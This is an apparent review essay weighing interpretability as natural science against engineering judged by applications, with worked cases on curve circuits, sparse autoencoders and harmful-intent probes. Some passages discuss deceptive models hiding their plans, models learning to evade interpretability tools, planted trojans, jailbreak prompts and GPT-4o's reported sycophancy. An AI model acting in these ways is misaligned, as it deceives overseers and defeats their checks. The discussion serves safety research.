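# Should interpretability be pursued as natural science or as engineering judged by its applications?

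## What interpretability is, and the case for treating it as a natural science

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a neural network produces its outputs. A network is made of layers, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes them on. Interpretability is needed because engineers don't write the weights themselves. They choose the network's shape and a training procedure, which adjusts the weights, billions of them in a large language model, until the outputs score well on the training data. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a long review of the field, point out that developers need not understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. An engineer who can print every weight in a chatbot may still be unable to explain why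 it produced one word rather than another.

Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations. Its basic data are activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes an input. A feature is a direction in those activations that responds to a describable property of the input, such as a curved edge or a mention of Texas. A direction here is a weighted mix of neurons, the network's individual units. A circuit is a small set of features, with the weights connecting them, that carries out a computation.

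Single neurons often make poor features because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. Two simpler tools also come up often in the debate. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on activations to detect a property chosen in advance. A steering vector is a direction added to or subtracted from the activations to change the network's behaviour.

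The review by Sharkey and colleagues has coauthors from every side of the argument, including Stephen Casper of MIT, who has pressed the engineering case hardest, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, and Joshua Batson and Jack Lindsey of Anthropic. It opens by stating that the field aims to understand networks "in order to accomplish concrete scientific and engineering goals". The engineering goals include monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and editing their internals. The scientific goals include learning what a network has picked up about, say, protein folding that no human knows. Even the review's definition of understanding is partly practical, since it includes being able to use knowledge of a network's mechanisms to predict what it will do or to achieve some other practical end with it.

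Neither camp denies that both kinds of goal matter, but they disagree about what makes a result good. The review's highest standard is beating fair baselines on real tasks, where a baseline is the simplest reasonable method for the job. It warns that studying a few convenient networks in depth "risks merely making true statements about neural network structure". It also concludes that progress will be fastest if researchers pursue both goals at once. This conclusion reflects less agreement than the author list suggests, because the review is a synthesis that does not commit any individual author to its claims. Pursuing both goals also doesn't settle how to judge a true result that has not yet been useful to anybody.

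### Small claims about small circuits

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI and later a co-founder of Anthropic, thinks the field should aim for true statements of that kind. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) starts from Thomas Kuhn's history of science, which separates periods when a scientific community shares a paradigm from periods when it has none. The paper argues that interpretability has no paradigm yet. Its researchers do not agree on what the objects of study are, which methods to use, or how to tell a good result from a bad one. Following Kuhn, the paper describes this as a time when researchers struggle to be productive.

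Researchers trained in deep learning wanted a benchmark, a fixed test that scores interpretability methods against each other, while those from human-computer interaction wanted user studies. Olah and colleagues set both aside and propose to study a network as a biologist studies an organism, by making falsifiable claims about it and testing them. They complain that the field tends to ask whether a method is useful instead of whether anyone is learning something true. They think this happens because it is very hard to say anything robustly true about a whole network, so people measure something easier.

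Olah and colleagues get around the difficulty by narrowing the claim. A circuit of a dozen features is small enough to study exhaustively, and a theory of it should let researchers predict what will change when they edit its weights. But knowing a fact about one circuit is far from knowing what the whole model will do. They think that, with enough effort, researchers could break statements about whole models down into statements about circuits. In 2020 that was a hope, and much of the programme's practical promise depends on it.

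The worked example is a family of neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1. Ten neurons in one of its early layers respond to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. The training objective does not include detecting curves. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020) explain what they mean by calling these neurons curve detectors: curves themselves cause the firing, rather than something that tends to accompany them; colour, brightness and texture have little effect; the neurons have no meaningful second function; and together the family covers all orientations.

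Then they test the claims in several ways. They used an optimiser to build images from scratch that made a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and it produced curves every time, even when the procedure rewarded variety. They drew artificial curves, some of which drove a neuron to 24 standard deviations above its average. One of them labelled more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations, and the labels matched well with how strongly the neuron fired. The results are less clear when the neuron fires weakly. It fires in about 11 percent of cases, mostly weakly, and many of those weak cases did not look like curves to the person labelling them. When cases are weighted by how much each level of firing contributes to the neuron's total output, curves and imperfect curves make up 55 percent. They attribute the rest to labelling errors and noisy images, and they show that some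 of the photographs labelled "unrelated" did contain faint curves.

The circuit explains how the neurons detect curves, and the evidence for it is in the weights. The previous layer contains cruder curve detectors. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each crude detector to each finished one, with one weight for every relative position in the image. When the two detectors have the same orientation, the strong positive weights form a curve, surrounded by weights that are slightly negative or zero. The natural interpretation is that the finished detector responds to short pieces of curve running in the right direction at each point along its own curve. When the orientations are opposed, the weights along the same path are negative, so a curve bending the wrong way suppresses the firing. Across the family of neurons, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the orientation each neuron detects.

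It is easy to read too much into a pattern this neat, and in a slide from *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (2020), Olah asks, "How do we know we aren't fooling ourselves?" One answer there comes from a different circuit in the same network, which handles animals' heads. Deleting the detector for right-facing heads and necks made the network misclassify animals that face right. For the other answer, which concerns the curves, Olah wrote a small Python program that filled in the weights of a blank network by hand, covering hundreds of neurons over five layers and following only the theory of how curve detection works. *Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) compared the handmade neurons with the natural ones and found that they respond in approximately the same way across a range of radii and orientations.

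The handmade network is the more demanding test. A fairly vague account of head detectors could be consistent with the results of the deletion experiment, but when a program sets every weight, the network's behavior can't depend on a component the researchers overlooked. The handmade network is still an approximation, and Olah and colleagues acknowledge a long tail of smaller weights whose role they cannot explain.

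Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. They also built a prototype that used the neurons to trace curves in photographs, though they said that classical algorithms designed for the purpose would probably work better. Someone who judges interpretability by its applications could dismiss the work for that reason, but by the standard of *Zoom In*, the curve circuit is among the best-supported results in the field.

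### Why Olah and Jermyn distrust the numbers

In *Reflections on Qualitative Research* (2024), written at Anthropic, Olah and Jermyn explain why they would not yet rely on benchmarks, even to supplement careful description. They start with Anscombe's quartet, four small datasets that share the same mean, standard deviation and correlation but look very different when plotted. Any single number leaves out most of what it summarises. Researchers in mature fields can work with such numbers because they have learned what is left out. Interpretability papers, they write, often define a metric, assert that it tracks some property of interest, and then measure the metric with great care. That care is misplaced, because the doubtful step is the assertion that the metric tracks the property at all.

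Anthropic tried tanh-regularization, a new way of training the dictionaries in sparse autoencoders, and the summary statistics looked promising. Its researchers discovered that the statistics were misleading only when they read through the resulting features.

The second part of the argument is about hypotheses. Numbers are useful for choosing between existing theories but much less useful for finding new ones, and Olah and Jermyn think interpretability still needs theories nobody has thought of. They compare the field's position to that of a physicist in the 1800s trying to explain why the Sun shines. Nuclear physics was not among the available theories, and no amount of careful measurement to choose between those theories would have led to it.

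If numbers are suspect, researchers need another way to tell discovery from wishful thinking. Olah and Jermyn propose the "signal of structure", a pattern so intricate that it cannot be noise or a product of the instrument and so must reflect something in the object, even if nobody yet understands what. Their model case is Robert Hooke's drawings of cells under the microscope, and another example is the weights between the curve detectors. Critics, including Casper, accuse the field of showing off hand-picked examples. A reply based on the signal of structure is that Hooke's cells would still have been real if he had first looked at hundreds of dull specimens and never mentioned them.

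The reply is a good argument that the structure exists, but a much weaker one for any particular interpretation of it. Olah and Jermyn partly concede this when they say that one could argue about what the curve weights mean. They also give a case where apparent structure is misleading. Some saliency maps, pictures meant to show which parts of an image a network relied on, look richly structured mainly because the original photograph was.

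Later work on the curve detectors shows that researchers can see a structure without knowing what it is. The 2020 plots had gaps at orientations to which no neuron in the family responded. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the network and recovered features that closely match the known neurons, along with new ones that fill several of the gaps. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), including Cammarata, searched for small groups of directions instead of the single directions that a sparse autoencoder finds. They argue that the curve detectors all read from one continuous manifold, a smooth shape in the space of activations, which would make the ten neurons look less like separate features and more like different readings of the same structure.

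That challenges the first claim in *Zoom In*, that features are directions and are the fundamental units of a network. Olah and colleagues had allowed for such an error. They modelled their claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Two of Schwann's claims survive in modern biology, but the third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. A natural scientist would find the episode encouraging, because the observations held up for six years while the theory explaining them improved. A sceptic would object that those six years were spent on ten neurons in an image classifier that was already old when the work began.

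### The programme applied to a language model

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether any of this would carry over to systems people use. They studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. Since its neurons are mostly uninterpretable, they first trained a replacement model that imitates the original using 30 million features that are easier to interpret. For a given prompt, they then drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the answer. They kept only the strongest connections and grouped related features by hand. The graph describes the replacement, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model, which they tested by intervening on the original.

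Their introductory example is the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model might have memorised the pairing, or it might first work out that the state is Texas. The graph showed "Dallas" features activating "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the "Dallas" features in the real model, the "Texas" features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model named other state capitals. They then ran the prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas, identified the features that represented California, and substituted them for the Texas features in the Dallas prompt, and the model answered "Sacramento".

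This is close to the test *Zoom In* proposed, except that it edits activations rather than weights. The researchers fixed their labels and groupings before they measured the effects, because labels chosen afterwards can be made to fit any result. They also warn that some of the internal effects agree with the graph by construction, so they rely most on changes in the model's answers. They found direct connections from "Dallas" to "Austin" alongside the two-step route, so the model reaches the answer both through Texas and by a shortcut.

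The researchers estimate that the method gives them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, though "satisfying" is their judgement, not a measurement. Even in the successful cases, they say they have captured only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. They call the published cases existence proofs and admit that the sample is biased.

They are nonetheless content to have the method judged on such cases, and they compare it to a microscope, whose usefulness ultimately depends on what scientists discover with it. This standard measures usefulness by further discoveries, which an engineer will find circular. The interventions partly answer this objection, because anybody can check the output "Sacramento", but they leave open whether knowing about the Texas step helps anyone do anything.

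Lindsey and colleagues have a better argument for exploring without a target, because they show that it turns up things nobody would have looked for. A linear probe is an easy way to test a hypothesis, but someone has to think of the hypothesis first. When the authors studied how the model writes rhyming couplets, they found that in about half the poems, features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" were already active before the line began. They had expected the model to improvise the line and choose a rhyme only at the end. A researcher with a probe might have thought to check the line break, but they say the result surprised them, while noting that they had not registered their expectations beforehand. They see a path toward auditing models for deception or hidden goals, but say there is a very significant chance that the present method would miss the computation that mattered.

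### The objection that networks are artefacts

A more basic objection to the comparison with cells and microscopes is that people made these networks. Every weight is recorded, every experiment can be repeated exactly, and a researcher can change any number in the network to any precision. On this view, natural science exists because nature came without a specification, and researchers already have the complete specification of a network.

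Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, accept all of those facts. They call interpretability "the strange science" because its objects are both artificial and formal. A network is a mathematical function, and mathematicians usually study functions by proof. But they argue that even with access to every weight, nobody can yet explain why a network generalises to new inputs in one way and not another, or reliably forecast its behaviour. They compare this to the position of a physicist who can see and move every particle in the universe and still has to work out the weather. The features that would explain the network's behaviour do not appear in the list of weights, so researchers have to posit them and look for evidence, as physicists did with subatomic particles. *Visualizing Weights* (2021), an article from Olah's circuits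 project, compares the weights to the machine instructions of a compiled program, which contain the whole program but are hard to read.

This shows that there is more to discover, but not that a network resembles an organism in the ways that make slow biological research worthwhile. A fact about cells stays true and holds across a great many species, but companies replace their models every few months. Olah and colleagues addressed this problem with a conjecture they call universality, that similar features and circuits form across different networks. A catalogue of circuits keeps its value if the conjecture is true, but if it is mostly false, they wrote, researchers would have to concentrate on a few especially important models "and hope they stop changing every year". In 2020 they called their evidence "anecdotal", since it consisted of curve detectors and a few other simple visual features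 that had turned up in several image classifiers.

Another difference favours the engineering view. People who build networks can try to build them differently, whereas biologists must study cells as they are. Sharkey and colleagues discuss training networks so that they are easier to break down into understandable parts, although many of the attempts so far have reduced performance.

### A date from the head of Anthropic

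Anthropic has been the main home of the natural-science view since Olah helped found it, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives other reasons for funding the work. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), he borrows Olah's remark that AI systems are grown more than they are built, and recounts the field's discoveries with evident pride, including the Dallas and Austin example. Then he asks, "So what?" He writes that even if researchers knew every feature and circuit in a model, a gap would remain between abstract theory and practical value. He mentions one early attempt to close that gap, in which teams searched a model for a flaw that colleagues had planted.

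Amodei wants a "brain scan" for AI, a check-up with a high probability of catching a tendency to lie, a drive for power, or a weakness that lets users get round the safeguards. Developers would run it, adjust the training, and run it again, as a doctor orders a second MRI to see whether a treatment is working. He regards this as a race, because he thought AI equivalent to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and considered it basically unacceptable to deploy such systems without knowing how they work. His version of interpretability has to be ready before those systems are, whereas a field following *Zoom In* can take as long as its subject needs.

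In April 2025, he wrote that Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. In the same essay, he made a more cautious forecast, betting strongly that a true "MRI for AI", one that works even on very advanced systems, will exist within five to ten years, which means 2030 at the earliest. The 2027 goal is the one that commits the company to something checkable. To check it, somebody will have to compare the number of problems interpretability caught with the number that existed, and report the result as a summary statistic.

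## The case for judging interpretability by competitive usefulness

Academic researchers were asking for practical results of this kind long before Amodei set a date for them. *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), by Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim, ranks ways of evaluating an explanation by how close they come to a real application. In the most demanding kind of study, experts use the explanation in their actual work, as when doctors diagnose patients with a model's help, and researchers measure whether the work improves. A cheaper study gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as predicting what the model will output. The cheapest involves no people. Researchers instead choose a formal property, such as the size of a decision tree, as a stand-in for clarity. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept this mainly where studies with people have already shown that the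 property matters. Olah and Jermyn also worry about unvalidated metrics, but they rely on careful description instead, whereas Doshi-Velez and Kim want researchers to validate the metrics.

### Two communities with the same methods

Most people who took up mechanistic interpretability came from outside academic interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024) that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) had been studying the internals of language models since about 2016. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular at their conferences. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image classifiers, to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps. Studying circuits was a new approach in computer vision. But when Olah's group moved on to language models in 2021, NLP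 researchers were already studying individual neurons, intervening on them and training probes.

The two groups rarely met. Many of the newcomers came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models could threaten human survival, and until mid-2023 they shared most of their findings on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some opposed formal publication because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI. Many language researchers did not know this community existed, and when its papers began to reach conferences, they complained that it was reinventing their methods. The language researchers had also learned from earlier mistakes. Early experiments with probes often lacked baselines, and many probes appeared to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. A researcher who has not read about that failure may not think to run the comparison.

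Stephen Casper made a similar complaint from inside the AI safety community in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), a series of twelve blog posts. He wrote that safety researchers had renamed existing problems. Their work on superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, overlaps heavily with older work on "disentanglement". Their search for models that behave well until a rare cue triggers bad behaviour is technically very close to the search for trojans, hidden behaviours that an attacker plants in a network during training. Renaming does practical harm when researchers do not know the older name for their problem, because they will not find the existing methods they ought to beat.

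### What an engineer would accept

Casper starts from the premise that AI safety is fundamentally an engineering problem. A model can pass every test its developers set and still have a serious flaw, and he values interpretability because it might expose such flaws. An engineer looking for them does not care whether the tool that finds them counts as interpretability. Casper tells a parable about two researchers who try to understand and fix an image classifier that shows racial bias. The moral is that nobody should prefer a difficult, interesting method to an easy one that works as well. He describes that preference as grading methods on different curves.

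He asks readers to imagine hearing that researchers have studied circuits so closely that they can repurpose an image generator to edit pictures, remove the neurons behind a classifier's biases, or discover hundreds of ways to fool a classifier by pasting one picture onto another. Other researchers had already done all of these things without studying circuits. He wants readers to notice that if they would be thrilled by these results only when they came from circuits, they are holding circuits research to a lower standard.

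Casper uses another example to explain what he counts as evidence. A researcher generates an image that strongly activates a neuron in an image classifier, and the image looks like a dog. At this stage, calling it a "dog neuron" is a guess. The researcher then runs photographs through the network and finds that pictures of dogs activate the neuron. Casper considers this evidence still too weak, because a neuron can respond to dogs while doing something more complicated. Finally, the researcher ablates the neuron (removes its contribution to the network), and the network stops recognising dogs but classifies everything else as before. Casper thinks the interpretation has been useful only once it passes this last test.

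He generalises this into three tests. An interpretation can help people predict how a model will handle inputs they have not tried, work out what to edit to control the model, or replace the model with a simpler program reverse-engineered from it.

Olah's programme already contained much of this. *Zoom In* proposed testing a theory of a circuit by editing its weights, which is close to Casper's test of control. The handmade curve detectors come close to his test of replacement, and he himself wrote that the work on curves left little room for plausible doubt. Casper adds a comparison with rival methods, in which the curve circuit would probably do worse than classical algorithms. The dog example is unfinished by the same standard, because nobody has checked whether retraining the classifier would be an easier way to remove its ability to recognise dogs.

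### A benchmark with planted flaws

A fair comparison of interpretability methods needs a known right answer, and interpretations of real networks rarely have one. To create known answers, Casper and his coauthors planted 12 trojans in image classifiers in 2023, each of which caused a misclassification when its trigger appeared in the input. They applied nine methods that synthesise images to reveal what a network responds to, showed the results to people, and asked them to identify the trigger in a multiple-choice test.

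Casper chose this task because it resembles searching for an unknown flaw. The trigger may not appear in the developers' data, so studying the model's mistakes on that data may not reveal it. Most interpretability tools explain how a network handles examples that somebody already has, so the team knew of only these nine suitable methods. Three of the four feature visualisation methods, which are related to the technique behind the dog image, did poorly. Even the better methods led people to the right answer less than half the time on average, and combining all nine gave the best results.

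These results can help a developer decide which tool to try first and how far to trust it, which is hard to judge from a set of well-chosen images. The benchmark is limited because a trojan is a well-defined flaw with a specific trigger, and a tool that finds planted flaws may miss those a model acquires by itself. But even tests this close to practice were rare. Casper found four papers with "interpretability" in the title at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, the largest in AI, and none connected its evaluation to anything of practical value.

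### Complaints about mechanistic work

One of Casper's four complaints about mechanistic work in particular is cherry-picking. The images in Olah's early papers are easy to interpret, but random samples from OpenAI's public collection are much harder. When another team asked people to predict how neurons would respond, real photographs that activated a neuron helped them more than generated images did. A reader objected that generated images can show which part of a photograph a neuron is responding to. Casper accepted this, but thought the original researchers should have measured the benefit on a task.

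Cherry-picking is also a problem for circuits, because a large network contains an enormous number of possible subnetworks. Researchers have made networks perform a task just by deleting the weights that did not help. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is therefore weak evidence that the full network uses that subnetwork.

Casper objected to toy tasks because nobody needs a neural network for a problem that a person can solve with a simple program. The failures that worry safety researchers are unlikely to have such simple mechanisms. Mechanistic work also scales badly, since experts have to come up with each hypothesis themselves, and easy tasks hide how hard that step is. He concluded that automating that step was the only mechanistic work safety researchers should prioritise. He also complained that the field had not produced competitive tools that engineers could use on real problems.

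Later research has weakened some of these complaints. Lindsey and colleagues worked on a commercial model, and their method drafted each graph automatically. But they did not show that it beats any other method at a practical task.

A lack of tools need not mean that a field is failing. In the comments on Casper's first post, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, pointed out that a sound plan might depend on components that researchers are still building. Casper knew of no plan spelled out in this way. Neel Nanda suggested Anthropic's work on superposition, which he considered an important step toward understanding circuits in language models. Greenblatt thought many people were following a rougher intuition that this sort of work had to be helpful. He worried that this could misdirect their effort and that it made progress hard to judge.

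### How much exploration is enough

Casper supports exploratory work. To the argument that researchers simply need to find out what is going on inside networks, he answers, "Hell yeah we do." But he objects to exploration taking up most of the effort, and he thinks those who do it should be able to explain how it might lead to something useful.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Casper gave three reasons for pushing toward applications. He said that powerful AI might arrive soon, that most interpretability research in the safety community was aimed at basic understanding and needed a counterweight, and that applications give clearer signals of whether the field is making progress. He added that people had been making much the same case for basic science since about 2017, without particularly remarkable progress. The first two reasons depend on circumstances. If AI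 were advancing slowly, or if most of the field were already doing applied work, Casper's reasoning would favour more exploration.

He kept adding to the sequence. Before Anthropic published a major paper on sparse autoencoders in May 2024, he gave probabilities for ten things it might accomplish. His scoring rule implies that he expected 3.74 successes, and he counted three. One of them was a proof of concept on a useful type of task, but the paper did not show that the method could find and remove a harmful behaviour better than competing methods.

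Casper began to wonder whether Anthropic's interpretability research was safety washing, work that makes a company look careful without making its products safer. A shortfall of 0.74 is weak evidence for that charge, and he relied more on the missing baselines and on publicity that he thought oversold the results. One reader replied that it was important to learn whether the method worked on large models at all, and that independent researchers could not have run that experiment.

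Later that year, Casper sorted interpretability research into five levels of rigour: speculation, basic science, demonstrations on toy or convenient problems, competitive engineering, and a net benefit to safety. He thought the field had barely reached competitive engineering. He was most impressed by the work of Schut and colleagues, who extracted new concepts from AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, and taught them to skilled chess players. He expected more progress soon. Nanda had set up a prediction market on whether sparse autoencoders, or similar methods, would beat baselines on a practical task within a year, and Casper thought the market's estimate of 63 percent was too low.

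Requiring a net benefit to safety goes beyond his original standard. A tool can beat every alternative and still make the world less safe if companies mainly use it to build more capable models.

### Segerie's case against looking inside

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie had already taken the argument further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). He reviewed Nanda's list of 20 ways interpretability might reduce AI risk and rejected most of them. He thinks that for nearly every goal there is a more direct method that does not involve looking inside the model.

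Segerie mainly criticizes the hope that interpretability will catch a model that deceives its overseers. One proposal is to list every feature in a network and check for dangerous ones. He points out that a feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that is good at spotting guns. Danger comes from how abilities combine, and a model may not do any reasoning about deception until it gets an opportunity to deceive. He would rather keep models reasoning in plain English and monitor what they write.

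Segerie also gives a case where success on an engineering task made a system look much safer than it was. Casper had praised a Redwood project to build a very reliable detector of injuries in text. The team cut the share of injuries the detector missed from 2.5 percent to 0.003 percent on ordinary test data. But people using a tool designed to help them fool the detector still needed only 26 minutes to find a failure, up from 13.

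Segerie was sceptical that people could learn radically new things from a network's internals, and cited an earlier study of AlphaZero that had yielded no fundamental insight into chess. The results Schut and colleagues published later the same year weakened this particular doubt.

Some of the best answers to Segerie are in the comments on the post. One commenter argued that neither Galileo nor the early researchers of electricity could have justified their work by describing its applications. Segerie replied that this argument would excuse any research at all. The commenter then offered a narrower criterion, that researchers should look for deep problems with fascinating phenomena, especially where experiments give quick feedback. Interpretability meets this criterion, but that does not settle how many people should work on it. Segerie had noted that 14 of 16 final projects at one AI safety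 training programme were about interpretability, and even this commenter thought that junior researchers were probably focusing on it too much.

Segerie's post quoted Evan Hubinger's warnings about how hard it is to detect deception. Hubinger objected that the post left out the other half of his view, which is that the alternatives are even harder. A deceptive model doesn't have to write its plans where anyone can read them, and training it not to write them down might only teach it to hide them better. Hubinger hopes interpretability will let developers select for the kinds of thinking they want. But this plan is also subject to a warning in the post that training a model against an interpretability tool rewards it for evading the tool.

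A researcher at Google DeepMind defended practical tasks for a different reason. The researcher argued that people who do not really understand a model will fail when they try to fix it, so the task "keeps you honest" even if another method would do the job better today. Unlike Casper's standard, this one uses the task to check understanding, so a method can pass without beating any rival.

### Starting from the top

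Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, argue that it is a mistake to start from a model's smallest parts. Meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following molecules, and psychologists do not explain a person's behaviour neuron by neuron. The weights of an advanced model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might fill a paragraph. If a paragraph were enough to explain the model, they argue, nobody would have needed such a large one. A short explanation also leaves out unusual cases, where the risks often are.

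This is a strong argument against anyone who expects to explain a model in a paragraph. One commenter on Segerie's post instead imagined an explanation of a trillion-parameter model that would run to at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages, and that people could query for answers. But the commenter thought that mechanistic work would need to succeed on roughly this scale to compete with simpler methods, and that it was very far from doing so.

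Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record. In 2023, DeepMind researchers spent months finding the components that Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, used for a single task. When they slightly changed the task's format, those components performed worse, which suggests that other parts of the model were involved.

Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer representation engineering, which starts with a characteristic of the whole model, such as honesty. A researcher records the model's activations on contrasting examples, finds the pattern that separates them, and strengthens or weakens it, often with a steering vector. The researcher doesn't need to know which circuit produces the pattern. Hendrycks and Hiscott write that this approach has made models more honest, made them harder to attack, and made them unlearn knowledge with dangerous uses.

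That list is incomplete evidence by Casper's standard, because the essay does not compare these results with prompting or ordinary retraining. Segerie was unsure whether steering vectors offered much beyond prompting. When Andy Zou, Hendrycks and others introduced representation engineering in 2023, Yonatan Belinkov, a member of the older research community and a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that their paper failed to engage with about five years of related work. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that that earlier work included direct precedents and improved baselines.

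Christopher Potts (2025) responds to sceptics in general in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, and does not name Hendrycks. He rejects the claim that networks are too complex to understand, arguing that they are closed, deterministic systems built by people. He says they should therefore be easier to understand than living things, whose complexity does not discourage biologists. His argument is a good reason to attempt interpretability, but it isn't evidence that the attempt will succeed.

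Potts has better evidence that interpretability can be useful. In 2013, Zeiler and Fergus developed a way of analysing image classifiers and used it to find one that outperformed the best at the time. More recently, researchers discovered induction heads, components that help a language model continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and this led to better designs for another type of language model. Segerie agrees that the discovery had this influence, but counts it as a harm because it made AI more capable.

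Potts concedes that he has no success story for interpretability in safety. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and its developers fixed the problem by changing its training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody used circuit analysis to find or fix the problem. Potts writes that if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would rely on massive adversarial testing in the near term. He would also invest seriously in interpretability for the long term, because he expects those tests to start failing as the stakes rise.

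## How interpretability methods have performed on practical tasks

In 2024, Casper predicted that sparse autoencoders would soon beat baselines on a practical task. Few researchers had carefully compared the two by then. In 2025, two teams with some members in common did so, and both chose probing as the task.

A sparse autoencoder takes an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, a list of $n$ numbers from one layer of the model. Its encoder computes a value for each of $m$ latents, where $m$ is much larger than $n$:

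$$\mathbf{z} = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}})$$

The function $f$ sets many of these values to zero. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction $\mathbf{d}_j$ per latent, each scaled by that latent's value:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_{j=1}^{m} z_j\,\mathbf{d}_j + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\|\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1\right]$$

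The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the latents' values, which penalizes the autoencoder for using many at once. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Some newer designs limit the number of active latents directly. Neither term rewards a latent for being meaningful. People or language models label the latents afterwards by reading the text that activates them.

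A linear probe learns from labelled examples. It gives each number in the activation a weight and converts the total into a probability that the property is present:

$$p = \sigma(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x} + b)$$

Here $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Researchers call this probe dense, because it can draw on all $n$ numbers. A sparse probe uses only $k$ latents. To choose them, researchers take each latent $i$ and compare its average value on the examples that have the property, $\mu_i^{+}$, with its average on those that don't, $\mu_i^{-}$:

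$$s_i = \left|\mu_i^{+} - \mu_i^{-}\right|$$

They keep the set $I$ of the $k$ latents with the largest differences and fit the probe $p = \sigma\left(\sum_{i\in I} v_i z_i + c\right)$. When $k$ is 1, the probe is a threshold on a single latent.

### Detecting a concept that somebody has already named

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether sparse probes could detect harmful intent in prompts to Google's small open model Gemma 2 9B. They wanted a task that people outside interpretability cared about and where they thought sparse autoencoders might have an advantage.

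The probes' 4,046 training examples mixed harmful and harmless requests. Some harmful requests were wrapped in jailbreaks, text meant to get round a model's safeguards. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but asked only, for instance, how many words it had. Another 3,850 examples came from different datasets and used jailbreaks and disguises that were absent from the training data. A probe that had learned only the quirks of the training data would fail on these.

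The team expected sparse probes to do better on the second set. With enough data, any probe learns to ignore random noise, but it can still learn spurious correlations, which are patterns that predict the label only in the training data. A dense probe can use many weak correlations of this kind. The team assumed that harmful intent was a fairly simple combination of concepts such as danger and violence, and that a good autoencoder would represent each concept with one latent or a small cluster of latents. A probe limited to a few of these latents should then detect harmful intent while missing most of the spurious correlations.

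On a scale where 1 means that a probe ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one, the dense probes scored 1.0 on the training data and about 0.999 on the new distribution. Single latents could not fit the training set. Probes using about 20 latents could, but they did distinctly worse than the dense probes on the new distribution. The difference was small in absolute terms, since sparse probes with about five or more latents came close to the dense ones, but it was the opposite of what was predicted.

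Smith and colleagues suspected that their autoencoders did worse because they had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, but fine-tuning on chat data closed only about half the gap. Dense probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions instead of the original activations lost up to 0.048 on the new distribution, because the autoencoder had discarded information that the task needed.

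They could not say why the sparse probes lost. The dictionary may have lacked the right latents, or harmful intent may not be a simple combination of concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder might lose. They did not think this result alone justified a change of direction, but other groups had found similar failures when they used autoencoders to remove knowledge from models or to steer them.

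Smith and colleagues therefore gave lower priority to research on understanding and improving sparse autoencoders, "at least for the short term". They kept autoencoders as a tool, especially for exploring puzzling behaviour, and said they might return to the research if somebody made progress on its main problems. They also speculated that the field had invested too much in the method, though results from one task are not enough to support that claim.

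Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a much broader test in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, published at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. They collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page. For each task, they imagined a practitioner who tries five ordinary methods, picks the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to unseen test data. They then added sparse probes with 16 or 128 latents to the options and repeated the process, since a useful new method should raise the final score.

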